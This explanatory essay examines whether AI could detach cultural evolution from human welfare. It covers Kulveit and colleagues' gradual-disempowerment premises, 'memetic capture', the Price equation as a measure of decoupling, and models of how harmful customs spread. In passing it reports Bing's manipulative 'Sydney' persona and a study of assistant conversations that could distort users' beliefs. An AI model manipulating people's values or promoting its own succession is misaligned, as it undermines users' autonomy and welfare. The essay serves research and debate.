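# Cultural evolution, machine culture and the claim that AI could detach culture from human welfare

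## The claim that AI could loosen culture's tie to human welfare

Cultural evolution is the change over time in the beliefs, skills, customs, styles and values that people learn from one another. Researchers in the field treat a culture as a population of *cultural variants*, which are competing versions of one idea or practice, much as a biologist treats a species as a population of animals that differ slightly. The people or machines that hold a variant and can pass it on are its *hosts*. Evolution can happen without anyone intending the outcome. It requires only that variants differ, that hosts copy them accurately enough for the differences to last, and that some variants gain more new hosts than others.

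In his talk *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Jan Kulveit uses the many versions of Black Forest cake as an example. Some taste better, some use ingredients from the local shop, some are easy to explain to a friend, and since Instagram appeared, some may spread because they photograph well.

*Cultural fitness* measures this success as the number of new hosts a variant gains per existing host in one copying round. Suppose 100 cooks use one version of the cake, and by the time they stop baking they have taught it to 110 others. Its cultural fitness is 1.1. If that rate holds for ten rounds, the version will have about 259 cooks. A rival that also starts with 100 cooks but has a fitness of 0.9 will have about 35. Because cultural fitness measures only spread, a cake that spreads because people enjoy eating it can have exactly the same fitness as one that spreads because it looks good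 on a phone.

Some writers on AI risk think culture's dependence on people has done much to keep it compatible with human welfare, and that AI systems could end that dependence. Kulveit points out that no cake recipe runs to millions of words, uses the notation of quantum field theory, or kills the cook. Every recipe so far has had to fit within the limits of human memory and attention, and has needed a cook who survives to use it again. The rest of culture has depended on people in the same way.

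### The argument in six premises

The fullest statement comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their subject is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps of AI adoption, with no sudden seizure of power by an AI system. The part about culture runs like this:

1. A cultural variant can spread by benefiting people or by exploiting them.
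2. Variants have depended on human hosts, and this dependence has bounded the harm they do.
3. AI systems can replace human cognition in every role in cultural evolution: creating variants, passing them on and choosing among them.
4. Selection will then favour variants that AI systems easily understand and transmit.
5. Cultural change will also speed up, and will outrun the defences that societies build against harmful variants.
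6. So culture may become far more harmful to people than it has been.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since useful remedies and chain letters both spread. Premise 2 can be called the *host-dependence limit*. A variant that ruins its hosts loses its means of spreading, as the Xhosa cattle-killing prophecy of 1856 did after its believers starved. Tom Davidson, a critic of the wider argument, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that past cultures had to keep people alive and economically productive, and that this constraint lapses once AI makes human labour obsolete.

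A trivial example from Kulveit's talk illustrates premises 3 and 4. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, based on an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. People would not have settled on this recipe among themselves, and it lasted as long as it did because it spread partly through AI systems, which do not eat.

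Between premises 3 and 4, though, the argument moves from what AI systems *can* do to what selection *will* favour. Davidson stops agreeing at this step. AI systems may well produce most books, films and arguments, but if people still own most of the wealth, they will dominate demand, and whoever makes culture will have to make what people want.

### A small niche or a culture run for machines

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, conceded much of this objection in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He expects a niche for culture that suits people as long as they have some resources, but it could be tiny compared with a faster and much larger body of culture that machines pass to one another.

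In the mild outcome, human culture thrives, perhaps more than it does today, but is marginal. People have more good novels than they could ever read but little say over the ideas that guide the wider economy. This does not obviously harm anyone. Duvenaud worries that human culture's niche would be precarious, since the larger system could overwhelm it in many ways. He allows that it might also survive indefinitely if property rights hold and people keep control of their institutions.

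In the severe outcome, culture operates for and between machines, and what happens to people does not affect which variants succeed. One commenter on Kulveit's talk asked why anyone should expect such a culture to be hostile to people rather than indifferent to them. Another noted that most ideas today spread without Xhosa hosts, and the Xhosa now number more than nine million. This is a good objection, because removing the host-dependence limit removes a penalty on harmful variants without rewarding harm.

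The argument therefore also needs a reason why harming people would help a variant spread. Kulveit's reason is that a variant gains if it convinces people to put their resources into spreading it through AI systems. His examples include the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs and should receive its wealth, and a culture that gradually restricts human autonomy in the name of preventing harm. Duvenaud makes a similar point about power. While people hold votes or vetoes that matter, selection favours whatever changes their minds or gets round them. Once they hold only a small negotiated niche, the pressure to disempower them further mostly stops. If that is right, the danger is greatest while people still have power or resources worth taking.

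### Selection and speed are separate problems

Premises 4 and 5 usually appear together, but either could be true without the other. If a variant starts with N hosts, has cultural fitness W and goes through n rounds of copying a year, it has N × W^(n×t) hosts after t years. Premise 4 is about W, while premise 5 is about n and how it compares with the time a society needs to recognise a harmful variant and respond.

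Speed alone could let a harmful practice spread further before people reject it. For example, a harmful diet that appeals to people at first might have a fitness of 1.1 and begin with 1,000 followers. Five years might pass before the damage shows and doctors and journalists turn people against it. With one round of copying a year, the diet would have about 1,600 followers by then. With one round a month, it would have about 304,000. (The second figure is too high because real fads run out of recruits, but faster copying would still give the diet more followers.) In both cases people do all the selecting, with the same tastes. AI systems only shorten the time between one person taking up the diet and the next person doing so.

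In another case, the pace stays at one round a year but the selection changes. A custom that is bad for people has a fitness of 0.98 among human hosts, so 1,000 hosts shrink to about 364 over fifty years. If machine hosts that copy it readily are added and raise its average fitness to 1.02, it grows from 1,000 hosts to about 2,700 in the same time. Delaying the spread of new variants would hardly help with the custom, though it would help a great deal with the diet. A society would have decades to act against the custom, provided that somebody noticed it.

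### Whether people would notice

Davidson finds it reassuring that the change would be gradual, because people could study it as it unfolds and would have every incentive to stop it if they were losing out. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that this reassurance does not extend to culture. Workers know when they cannot find a job, and citizens can tell when their votes stop mattering, but people judge a culture by values they learned from it. If AI systems reshape those values, people will want different things and may not feel a loss. Kulveit similarly predicts, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, ideologies that relieve people's distress about AI by presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

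Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents gradually replace human communities in making, choosing, passing on and disputing cultural variants, until culture no longer evolves mainly for people's good or in response to what they want, and people can no longer recognise that they have been displaced. The last condition excludes any episode that people notice and argue about, yet Sahoo's own small-scale example, the manipulative "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, was in the news within weeks.

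The larger difficulty is that satisfaction surveys cannot show whether AI-made culture is good for people. People would be happy with it if it were good for them, but Sahoo's account predicts that they would be happy under capture too. Complaints do not settle the matter either, since a believer in capture can always reply that the process is incomplete. Today's values are also an unreliable standard. Duvenaud remarks that people who measure moral progress by closeness to their own values will find the past worse the further back they look, and should expect the future to look alien and wrong for the same reason. A shift that would appal people now might therefore be capture or ordinary moral change.

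In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue that as AI models measure a culture's present state more precisely, forecasts of where it is heading get worse, because the same models now influence the culture they measure.

Some evidence on whether people notice comes from single conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over value judgements or value-laden decisions. The most common severe problem, a serious potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems received more approval than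 the baseline, which fits Sahoo's account. But some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They noticed because they could compare the message with their memory of themselves, whereas a population whose values shift over twenty years may have no comparable memory to check against.

Sahoo proposes a measure that does not rely on what people report feeling, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

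- how much attention goes to work that humans made
- how many curation decisions people meaningfully oversee
- how much of their social time people spend with other people
- how diverse AI output is, relative to human output

A country with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 would get 0.6 overall if they were weighted equally. Wiblin's summary of the Duvenaud interview mentions a related index, the planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, to track how much agency people are losing. Sahoo's index would be good evidence on whether AI systems are taking over human roles but poor evidence of harm, because a country where machines write most of the songs and people are healthier and happier as a result could score just as low.

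### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would be in trouble if customs that look exploitative kept turning out, on close study, to benefit the people who follow them.

The host-dependence limit in premise 2 may never have existed, or it may have mostly disappeared already. Historians could show that it never existed by finding customs that ruined their hosts generation after generation and still spread because new recruits kept arriving. On the second possibility, Robin Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* says that selection pressures on the world's cultures are much weaker than they were centuries ago, at least for norms and status markers, and AI did not cause that change. Hanson sees falling fertility as a likely symptom, but lives have also become longer and healthier over much of the same period. If Hanson is right that selection has weakened, something other than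 host dependence has helped keep culture tolerable, and AI might leave that other factor in place.

It would be strong evidence against premise 3 if culture that passed only between machines went stale or turned to nonsense without fresh human material. It would also count against the premise if people kept refusing machine-made stories, teachers and friends once they knew they were machine-made.

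Premise 4 could be tested directly by giving the same variants to chains of people and chains of AI systems and comparing which survive. If the same variants survive in both, machine selection is not a new pressure. There is some reason to expect overlap, because people also select among AI systems. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they do this by training the systems on human feedback and by favouring some models over others. This pulls machine behaviour towards human preferences, but people's preferences can differ from their welfare. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model built to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher.

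Premise 5 would lose support if norms and values, as opposed to slang and jokes, changed no faster where people use AI heavily. It would also lose support if defences sped up, for example because people's own AI advisers warned them in time. Social media is a partial test, since platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them prosper. A commenter on Kulveit's talk thinks the most plausible interpretation of that test is that such dynamics do not threaten humanity's existence.

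The conclusion, premise 6, would look wrong if premises 3 to 5 came true and the people most exposed to machine-made culture still did as well as everyone else in health, lifespan and friendship. This could happen if, as Davidson predicts, people whom AI exploits visibly do badly and lose status, and others, including the next generation, copy those who flourish. This prediction about whom people imitate can be checked, and it is most convincing where harm comes quickly and reaches some people before others. If everyone adopts a harmful belief at once, or the harm takes decades to appear, people have no one visibly doing better to copy.

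## What it means for culture to part from human interests

Davidson expects people to copy those who flourish, but flourishing can mean having many followers, many children, everything one wants or a good life. A person can have one of these without the others. Writers on culture and AI often conflate these four standards, and the claim that culture could work against human interests means something different under each.

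### Four yardsticks

Cultural fitness is the number of new hosts a variant gains. *Biological fitness* is how well the people who hold the variant survive and reproduce, and a variant that lowers it is *maladaptive*, whether or not anyone objects. Preferences are what hosts want, judged by what they choose or say they want. Welfare is how well their lives go. Some philosophers define welfare as getting what one wants, which would merge welfare with preferences. But they usually mean what a person would want if fully informed and thinking clearly, and people often choose something else.

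The small family and smoking score very differently on the four.

| Yardstick | Small family | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural fitness | High since the nineteenth century | High for much of the twentieth century, now low in many countries |
| Biological fitness | Lower | Slightly lower, since most of the deaths come after people have had their children |
| Preferences | Most people who have small families want them | Smokers want the next cigarette, and many wish they had never started |
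| Welfare | Probably better for many people | Worse |

Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd helped to found *dual-inheritance theory*, which treats genes and culture as two systems of inheritance that shape each other. The small family is one of their main examples of a maladaptive variant, but they say it may suit people well. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) mentions one possible explanation for its spread, that the careers that make people worth copying also leave them with fewer children. Even so, a parent of two may have more money, more sleep and more time for each child than a parent of eight. Conversely, a norm that pushes women to bear eight children they do not want raises biological fitness and can make their lives miserable.

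In *Our Big Oops*, Robin Hanson argues that even people who don't care about being maladaptive should, because maladaptive lineages die out and then cannot achieve anything else their members wanted. He points to the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), whose numbers have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group would grow 32-fold in one century and about 33,000-fold in three. So the custom of having small families could have higher cultural fitness for two hundred years and then be overtaken by a custom that leads to more births, provided that the children of large families stay in their communities.

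That is a reason to watch biological fitness over the long run, but it does not show that small families are bad for the people who have them. Hanson's argument about later generations is stronger. He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and then shrink, and that innovation will stop. People born into that decline might well have worse lives, but this is a claim about welfare that birth rates alone cannot establish.

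Smoking shows why preferences are an unreliable measure of welfare. If we judged welfare by sales, every cigarette sold would count as a satisfied want, even though smoking harms the smoker. Social media engagement measures have the same weakness, because they record what people click on but not whether they were glad of it afterwards. Smoke also harms people who have never smoked, so a fair account of a cultural variant's effects has to include everyone it affects, as well as the people who adopt it.

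### Wants that culture has shaped

Regret is useful evidence about smoking because the wish to be healthy does not come from cigarettes. Many cultural variants leave people with no such independent wish. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) describes the goals and norms people have already learned as filters that define what seems to fit, and so affect what people accept next.

Suppose a man takes up a punishing exercise regime to lose weight, and over a year his fellow enthusiasts teach him to admire discipline and despise rest. If a friend asks whether the regime has been good for him, he will judge it by standards he picked up while following it. His answer may still be correct. He now thinks he used to be lazy, while his former self would have thought him dull and isolated, and neither set of standards is obviously the right one.

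Judging whether culture has parted from human interests first requires evidence that a cultural variant cannot change just by changing what people admire. A variant may lead a man to admire discipline, for example, but his admiration will not mend his failing knees. Sleep, pain, illness, lifespan and having friends to call on are reasonable measures.

People who have lived both ways can also help show whether a way of life serves its members. Neither converts nor leavers are neutral, because the change has altered how they see things, but if most people who leave a way of life do well and few go back, that is some evidence against it. People can only provide this evidence if they know about the alternatives and are free to try them. That freedom needs to be checked separately, since a population could be healthy and sociable even if others managed it entirely.

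The standard must also allow a strange new culture to pass if its people are healthier and less lonely than people today, understand how others live and can leave when they like. Choosing the measures beforehand and accepting either result avoids treating every change as decay. Some cases will still be hard to judge. If a society traded some years of life for more freedom, no one could tell from a health survey whether the trade was a good one.

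### Neutral drift and maladaptive drift

Writers on AI risk use *maladaptive drift* in culture to mean a sustained movement towards harmful variants, but in population genetics and most technical work on culture, drift means change by chance. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, trace some of the confusion to the anthropologists who first used the term "cultural drift" decades ago and conflated directional change with the build-up of random variation. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman expressed the idea of change by chance mathematically in 1981.

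Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, set out the standard model. In each round, N newcomers each copy a random person from the previous round or, with a small probability, invent something new. Nobody prefers any variant to any other. An existing variant's expected share of the population therefore stays the same, though its actual share drifts further from its starting point over time.

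Under random copying, a variant's share drifts more in a smaller population. If a variant has share p in a population of N people, the variance of its share after one round of copying is p(1 − p)/N. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* uses this relation to test for neutrality. If half of 100 people hold a variant, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so the next round will typically have between 45 and 55 holders. If half of 10,000 people hold it, the standard deviation is half a percentage point.

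Bentley and colleagues found that this model reproduced the pattern of a few very popular variants and many rare ones in American first names, patent citations and the decoration of German pottery from about 7,000 years ago. Other processes can produce the same pattern, though. Billiard and Alvergne report that later work on the same pottery rejected neutrality. Studies of first names and dog breeds also found that the ones that gained popularity fastest also lost it fastest, which random copying does not predict.

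People can choose carefully and still produce a pattern that fits the random-copying model. Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, applied the model to the names of 265 popes, who think hard about what to call themselves. They tested the record after each pope from the 44th onwards. The names were compatible with random copying at 83 of the 222 points, and at the other 139, popes had favoured common names more than chance would predict. Within shorter periods, popes clearly favoured rare names only in the eleventh to thirteenth centuries, when they revived old ones. From 1046 to 1144, 13 of 17 popes were the second of their name.

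"Drift" has a third meaning in machine learning, where it refers to any shift in the data a model has to handle. *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention* (Weile and Sekara, 2025) uses it this way in a study of 136 million Danish library loans. The mix of books borrowed changed at a nearly constant rate from month to month, a pattern that a model of purely random fluctuations did not reproduce. Danish tastes were therefore moving steadily, but the loans do not show whether readers were better or worse off.

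Neutral drift can still do harm. Hanson distinguishes predictable slides, in which people revert to older tendencies that culture had restrained, from random walks away from customs that used to work. A random walk is dangerous if the starting point was unusually good, because most directions then lead somewhere worse. Hanson compares it to a car that drifts off the road because the driver no longer steers well enough to follow the bends.

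### Putting a number on decoupling

*Decoupling* is a weak or negative relation between how well variants spread and how they affect the welfare of the people they touch. An equation that George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, devised for biology gives it a measure. Let w be the number of new learners per host, and let z be the variant's effect on the host's welfare. The change in mean welfare that selection causes in one round is

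Cov(w, z) / mean(w)

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Here it is the average, across hosts, of (w − average w) × (z − average z). It is positive if the variants that attract more learners are the ones that help people, and negative if they are the harmful ones.

Suppose 100 people hold one of two variants, and the welfare scale is an invented one.

| Variant | Hosts now | Effect on welfare (z) | New learners per host (w) | Hosts next round |
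|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −2 | 1.2 | 60 |
| B | 50 | +1 | 0.8 | 40 |

Mean welfare (z) starts at −0.5, and mean w is 1. Each host of A is 0.2 above the mean on w and 1.5 below it on z, so the product of these deviations is −0.3. Each host of B is 0.2 below the mean on w and 1.5 above it on z, which also gives −0.3. The covariance is the average of these products, so it is −0.3 too. After one round, A has 60 hosts and B has 40, and mean welfare is (60 × −2 + 40 × 1)/100, or −0.8. That is a fall of 0.3, which matches the change given by the equation.

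Chance could have produced some of this fall. If the 100 newcomers had copied at random, mean welfare would typically have moved up or down by about 0.15. A fall of 0.3 is twice that, which is suggestive at most. In a population of 10,000, the typical random movement would be 0.015, and a fall of 0.3 would be far too large to attribute to chance.

If w and z stayed as they are, mean welfare would fall to about −1.08 in the following round. The equation does not guarantee that they will, because it is an identity and not a forecast. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, compares it to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. That answer is useless as tactics but essential for anyone who does not know what winning is. Here, the equation defines "selection is making culture worse for people" as Cov(w, z) being below zero.

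Researchers have applied the equation to culture for some time. El Mouden, André and colleagues used it in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* to build a general framework that defines fitness, selection and altruism for culture as well as genes. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies it to the institutions of online communities. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) simulates how people harvest and monitor a shared resource, and splits the covariance into a part between individuals and a part between groups. The split matters because a harmful custom can spread within every group while the groups that hold it decline relative to others.

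Nettle comes closest to a measure of decoupling: the covariance between z, behaviour that leads to biological success, and how much a person is copied. For the custom of having small families, this covariance would be negative, because the people whom others copy have fewer children. If z stood for welfare instead, the covariance for the same custom and the same learners could well be positive. Anyone who claims that culture has become maladaptive should therefore specify which z they mean.

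### Changes made in copying

The formula so far assumes that a variant affects learners exactly as it affected the people they learned it from. In practice people forget parts, leave out what they dislike and add improvements. Price's full equation has a second term for this:

change in mean welfare = Cov(w, z)/mean(w) + mean(w × d)/mean(w)

Here d is the variant's effect on the learners minus its effect on the person they learned from. Suppose newcomers who take up A drop its worst feature, so it lowers their welfare by 1.5 instead of 2. Then d is +0.5 for A and zero for B. The second term is the average of 1.2 × 0.5 and 0.8 × 0, which is 0.3. This cancels the loss from selection, so mean welfare stays at −0.5 although the harmful variant has become more common. If newcomers had made A worse by the same amount, mean welfare would have dropped to −1.1.

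In biology this term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully whatever it encodes. People's purposes and habits affect how they copy, so in culture the term can outweigh selection. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over twenty rounds of learning. In one version, singers of intricate songs drew the most learners, but the learners forgot some of the details and replaced them with more obvious ones. Songs grew simpler round after round, even though selection favoured intricate ones.

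Experimenters can measure selection and transmission separately. Nettle describes a study of disgusting stories in which Eriksson and Coultas measured selection by recording which stories people chose to read, and transmission by recording how the stories changed when people retold them. Both selection and transmission favoured disgust.

The premise that selection will favour variants that AI systems easily understand and transmit concerns only the first term. An AI system that summarises a diet and omits the warning for people with kidney disease makes the diet more harmful without making it more popular. A researcher who only counted which diets spread would miss the damage. AI systems that routinely add the warning could also make a bad diet less harmful, even as they spread it.

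Calculating either term requires knowing who learned from whom, which is often unclear. Two colleagues who develop a theory together over months of argument each learn from the other, so it makes little sense to call one of them the parent. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all. A language model trained on many millions of texts is an extreme case. Researchers can calculate both terms in experiments with chains of people or AI systems, where they decide who learns from whom, but estimates in other settings will be rough.

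For machine hosts, such as the chatbots that recommended glue on pizza, z also has to be redefined as the effect on the people whom the machine's copy reaches. It is zero if the copy reaches nobody.

### Indifference and hostility

Culture is indifferent to people when the covariance is zero and hostile to them when it is negative. If B gained 1.2 learners per host and A only 0.8, the covariance would be +0.3 and selection would be improving people's lives. If both gained exactly 1, the covariance would be zero and selection would neither improve nor worsen people's lives. At −0.3, selection makes people's lives worse, even if no one intends harm.

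Losing the host-dependence limit should make culture indifferent to human interests, because the loss moves the covariance down towards zero but does not by itself make it negative. A preference for what AI systems can easily copy should have the same effect, unless what is easy for machines to copy also tends to be bad for people, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

Indifference can still lower welfare, because new variants keep arriving. If one learner in ten adopts a new variant that is, on average, one point worse than the one they would otherwise have copied, and the covariance is zero, mean welfare falls by 0.1 every round, entirely through the second term. A covariance of +0.1 would hold it steady. This is a numerical example of Hanson's random walk, in which selection neither favours bad variants nor removes them.

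The weak point in this argument is the assumption that new variants are worse on average than old ones. That is a good assumption for genetic mutations, which arise regardless of whether they help, but cultural inventors usually try to make something better, and companies train AI systems to produce what people approve of. If new variants were slightly better on average, culture could improve without selection. However, people might approve of things that are bad for them, as they did with cigarettes.

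Kulveit's argument about people's resources predicts hostility, since it holds that harm itself helps a variant spread. Even a slight tendency of this kind could matter a great deal, because the covariance equals the slope of w on z multiplied by the variance of z. If AI systems produced variants whose effects on people had twice the standard deviation, the same negative slope would cause four times the harm, and a positive slope would bring four times the benefit.

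A researcher could tell the two predictions apart by comparing the variants that spread fastest through AI systems with those that die out. Under indifference, the variants that spread should be no worse for people on average than those that die out. Under hostility, they should be worse, especially where people still have the most money, votes or attention to give away. If Duvenaud is right that the pressure mostly stops once people hold only a small niche, the covariance between a variant's spread and its benefit to people should be strongly negative at first, then rise towards zero after people have lost most of their resources and influence.

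## How harmful customs spread between people

People passed harmful customs to one another long before machines played a part in culture. Dual-inheritance theory, which Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began to put into equations in the 1970s, is the most developed account of how this happens. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, modelled a trait that nobody has at birth and some people acquire before adulthood, either by learning it as a skill or by catching it as an infection. Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, then used the methods of population biology to build a general theory.

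A child gets genes only from its two parents but can pick up habits and beliefs from anyone. Specialists call learning from parents vertical, learning from other adults of the parents' generation oblique, and learning from peers horizontal. The spread of harmful customs depends most on how much people learn from their parents and how much from everyone else.

An academic who has one child may, over forty years of teaching, lead five students to become academics. Her way of life has then spread to five more people, even if her child chooses another career. Her career has high cultural fitness and low biological fitness. Boyd and Richerson represent such cases by plotting genetic and cultural fitness separately against the same trait. If the trait is years spent in education, the number of years that produces the most children may be well below the number that produces the most imitators.

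### Why copying pays

Harmful customs can spread even if culture helps people on average. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, point to European explorers who became stranded in places where local people had lived comfortably for centuries. Every member of Franklin's well-equipped Arctic expedition died. Burke and Wills died in the Australian outback because they did not know how local people removed the poison from edible plants. No one works out such things alone in a few months. In the models that Chudek and colleagues review, copying others is useful when finding out for oneself is hard and the environment changes a good deal but not too much. Genes can adapt directly to an environment that hardly changes, and the older generation's habits are no use in one that changes completely every generation.

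People have *transmission biases*, which are regular tendencies to copy some people or some variants more than others. Chudek and colleagues review evidence for several. The last column adds how each could help a harmful variant spread.

| People tend to copy | Evidence | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Children copy a skilled stranger over a familiar teacher, and copy skilled people even after watching them deceive someone | Learners also pick up the skilled person's bad habits |
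| Successful people | Young children prefer people who have had random good luck | Learners mistake luck for good judgement |
| Prestigious people | Adults designing a virtual arrowhead copied those whom others had paid attention to, especially when they were struggling | Attention can go to people who are merely famous |
| The majority | Some people copy common choices more than their share would predict, while others ignore how common a choice is | A harmful custom is hard to shift once most people hold it |
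| Information about danger | Children remember that an animal is dangerous, and when they make mistakes they tend to assume danger | False alarms spread |

These tendencies can be useful on average and still do damage in particular cases. A young hunter who admires the best hunter in the camp cannot tell whether his success comes from his spears, his choice of hunting ground or the god he worships. Copying all of it is easier than testing each part. The same tendency helps a footballer sell underpants by appearing in advertisements. Chudek and colleagues also give the example of suicides, which rise after well-publicised suicides of famous people. Those who follow tend to resemble the famous person in sex and ethnicity. The rate does not dip in the following months, so many of these people would probably not have died otherwise. They copy a fatal act because natural selection shaped a general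 habit of learning from prominent people, and this habit operates even when the behaviour is harmful.

A learner could avoid such mistakes by checking everything, but checking takes time and effort. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, therefore suggest that gullibility may itself be an adaptation. (Some psychologists doubt that people are so gullible.)

### How much learning from parents protects against

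Learning from parents gives some protection against customs that reduce the number of children people have, because fewer children grow up with parents who hold those customs. A simple model shows how much protection this gives.

Suppose each young person learns a custom once. A share v of them learn it from a parent and the rest from someone else. People who hold the harmful variant of the custom have a fraction s fewer children than others. But young people who learn from someone other than a parent are a fraction b more likely to copy any given holder of the harmful variant than any given non-holder, perhaps because holders are more famous.

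While the variant is rare, 1,000 holders in one generation lead to this many in the next:

1,000 × [v(1 − s) + (1 − v)(1 + b)]

The first part counts those who learned from parents and the second those who learned from others. Multiplying out gives 1,000 × [1 − vs + (1 − v)b], so the variant spreads when

(1 − v)b > vs

Suppose a harmful custom reduces the number of children its holders have by a fifth (s = 0.2) but has a 5% copying advantage when people learn from anyone other than their parents (b = 0.05). If half of all learning comes from parents, 1,000 holders become 925 after one generation, but if only a tenth does, they become 1,025. The custom spreads when less than a fifth of learning comes from parents.

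A variant that passes the break-even point may still not reach everyone. As its holders become common, they increasingly compete with one another for learners, and their advantage shrinks. With these numbers, the variant takes over completely only if parents supply less than 16% of learning. If parents supply 18%, it stops spreading at half the population. Ram, Liberman and Feldman (2019) studied more elaborate models in which the parental share and the strength of selection vary over time or between places, and also found conditions under which both versions of a trait persist.

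Growth from 1,000 to 1,025 is also slow, since the number of holders would take 28 generations, or about 700 years, to double. A small copying advantage is therefore not much of a threat, even when parents teach little. But the break-even share of parental learning is b/(b + s), which rises quickly with b. A variant twice as likely to be copied (b = 1) would spread even if parents supplied 80% of learning.

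### Checking the condition against fuller models

Richerson and Boyd originally argued, using a 1984 model, that learning from non-parents favours maladaptive variants because parents are more likely than other adults to hold adaptive ones. Sano and Takezawa (2025) tested this in computer simulations of 1,000 individuals over 5,000 generations. They first asked whether natural selection would let children rely so heavily on non-parents, a question that the simple condition leaves out.

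In most of the simulations, children evolved to do between 10% and 50% of their learning from people other than their parents. The share rose to 71% only when there were just two versions of the custom, people with the better one had twice as many children, and the environment had a 50% chance of changing each generation.

McElreath and Strimling (2008), in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, explain why parents are a good source of helpful customs. People who hold such customs tend to have more children, so a child's birth is some evidence that its parents hold them. Suppose there are three couples. In the first, both partners hold a helpful custom and they have four children. In the second, only one partner holds it and they have three. In the third, neither does and they have two. A child who copies one of its parents at random has a 61% chance of learning the custom,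 while a child who copies a random adult other than its parents has a 44% chance.

This evidence is less useful after conditions change. If the old custom has just stopped working, the parents of large families know no more than anyone else, and a child does better to look outside the family for someone who has discovered what works now. The evidence is useless if the custom affects a child's chance of survival but not how many children a couple has. In McElreath and Strimling's model of that case, selection favours learning from parents only if parents are easier to copy accurately.

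Sano and Takezawa then fixed the share of non-parental learning and held the environment constant to see whether harmful customs would become common. Harmful versions never exceeded 20% of the population when they had no copying advantage and non-parental learning was at the levels that had evolved in the first set of simulations. A 5% copying advantage made little difference. When harmful versions were twice as likely to be copied, they reached 89% in one case, even though children learned from non-parents only 30% of the time.

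The simple condition agrees with all three results. When b is zero, the harmful variant can never spread, however little parents teach. In the 89% case, the helpful version raised reproduction by 10%, so s is about 0.09, and (1 − v)b, at 0.3, exceeds vs, at about 0.06. With the simulation's copying error rate of one in a hundred included, the formula gives a final share of about 90%. The condition is a fair summary of what happens in these models. It also corrects a common reading of Richerson and Boyd, because learning from outside the family only removes a protection against the harmful variant, which still won't spread unless something makes people copy it.

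Applying the condition to real people is harder because nobody has a good estimate of v. McElreath and Strimling call the evidence ambiguous. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues found that college students resemble their parents in beliefs and habits, but parents also pass on genes, and both generations learn from the same neighbours. People who say they learned something from their parents may also be giving the answer they think they should. In one of the better studies, the anthropologist Robert Aunger examined food taboos in the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Children got their first taboos from their parents, but what they later learned from other adults had a large effect on which foods they avoided.

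Aunger's finding points to a weakness in the condition, which assumes that people learn a custom once and keep it. Suppose instead that every child starts with its parents' version, and adults then have one chance a year to switch. If a harmful variant gains 5% more holders each year while it is rare, it grows about 3.4-fold over a twenty-five-year generation. If its holders also lose a fifth of their children, the growth falls to about 2.7-fold, so the variant still spreads even though parents supply all childhood learning.

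A yearly gain of 5% is modest for something people are keen to copy. McElreath and Henrich discuss hybrid corn, which became available to Iowa farmers in 1928 and which nearly all of them had adopted by 1941. It yielded about 20% more than older varieties. In a simple model where farmers compare results and tend to copy whoever did better, a 20% difference would have spread the corn far more slowly, and it took a 50% difference to match the actual thirteen years. A reproductive advantage of 20% would be very large in nature, so cultural selection can easily outpace natural selection on genes. This helps both good and bad ideas spread. Farmers adopted the corn quickly because they could easily see their neighbours' fields.

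### Heroin and useless remedies

Heroin spreads despite its severe harm because the harm comes late. When the psychiatrist R. de Alarcón traced heroin use through Crawley, a new town south of London, in the 1960s, he found young people passing the drug on to their friends. Patrick Hughes and Gail Crawford found a similar pattern in Chicago, where people who had recently started using did most of the recruiting. New users are more persuasive than long-term addicts because they have an exciting experience to share and still look well.

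Suppose each new user introduces 1.3 friends to heroin during the first year, and nobody afterwards. Ten new users in the first year would lead to about 37 new users in the sixth. This figure is the same whether users later lose five years of life or thirty, because they have finished recruiting by then. But if the damage showed after three months and users then stopped recruiting, each would introduce only about 0.3 friends and the outbreak would die out. How soon the harm shows therefore affects the spread far more than how severe it is. The spread would not slow if users had fewer children, because hardly anyone learns heroin use from a parent. Younger brothers and sisters may still be put off after watching the first users decline.

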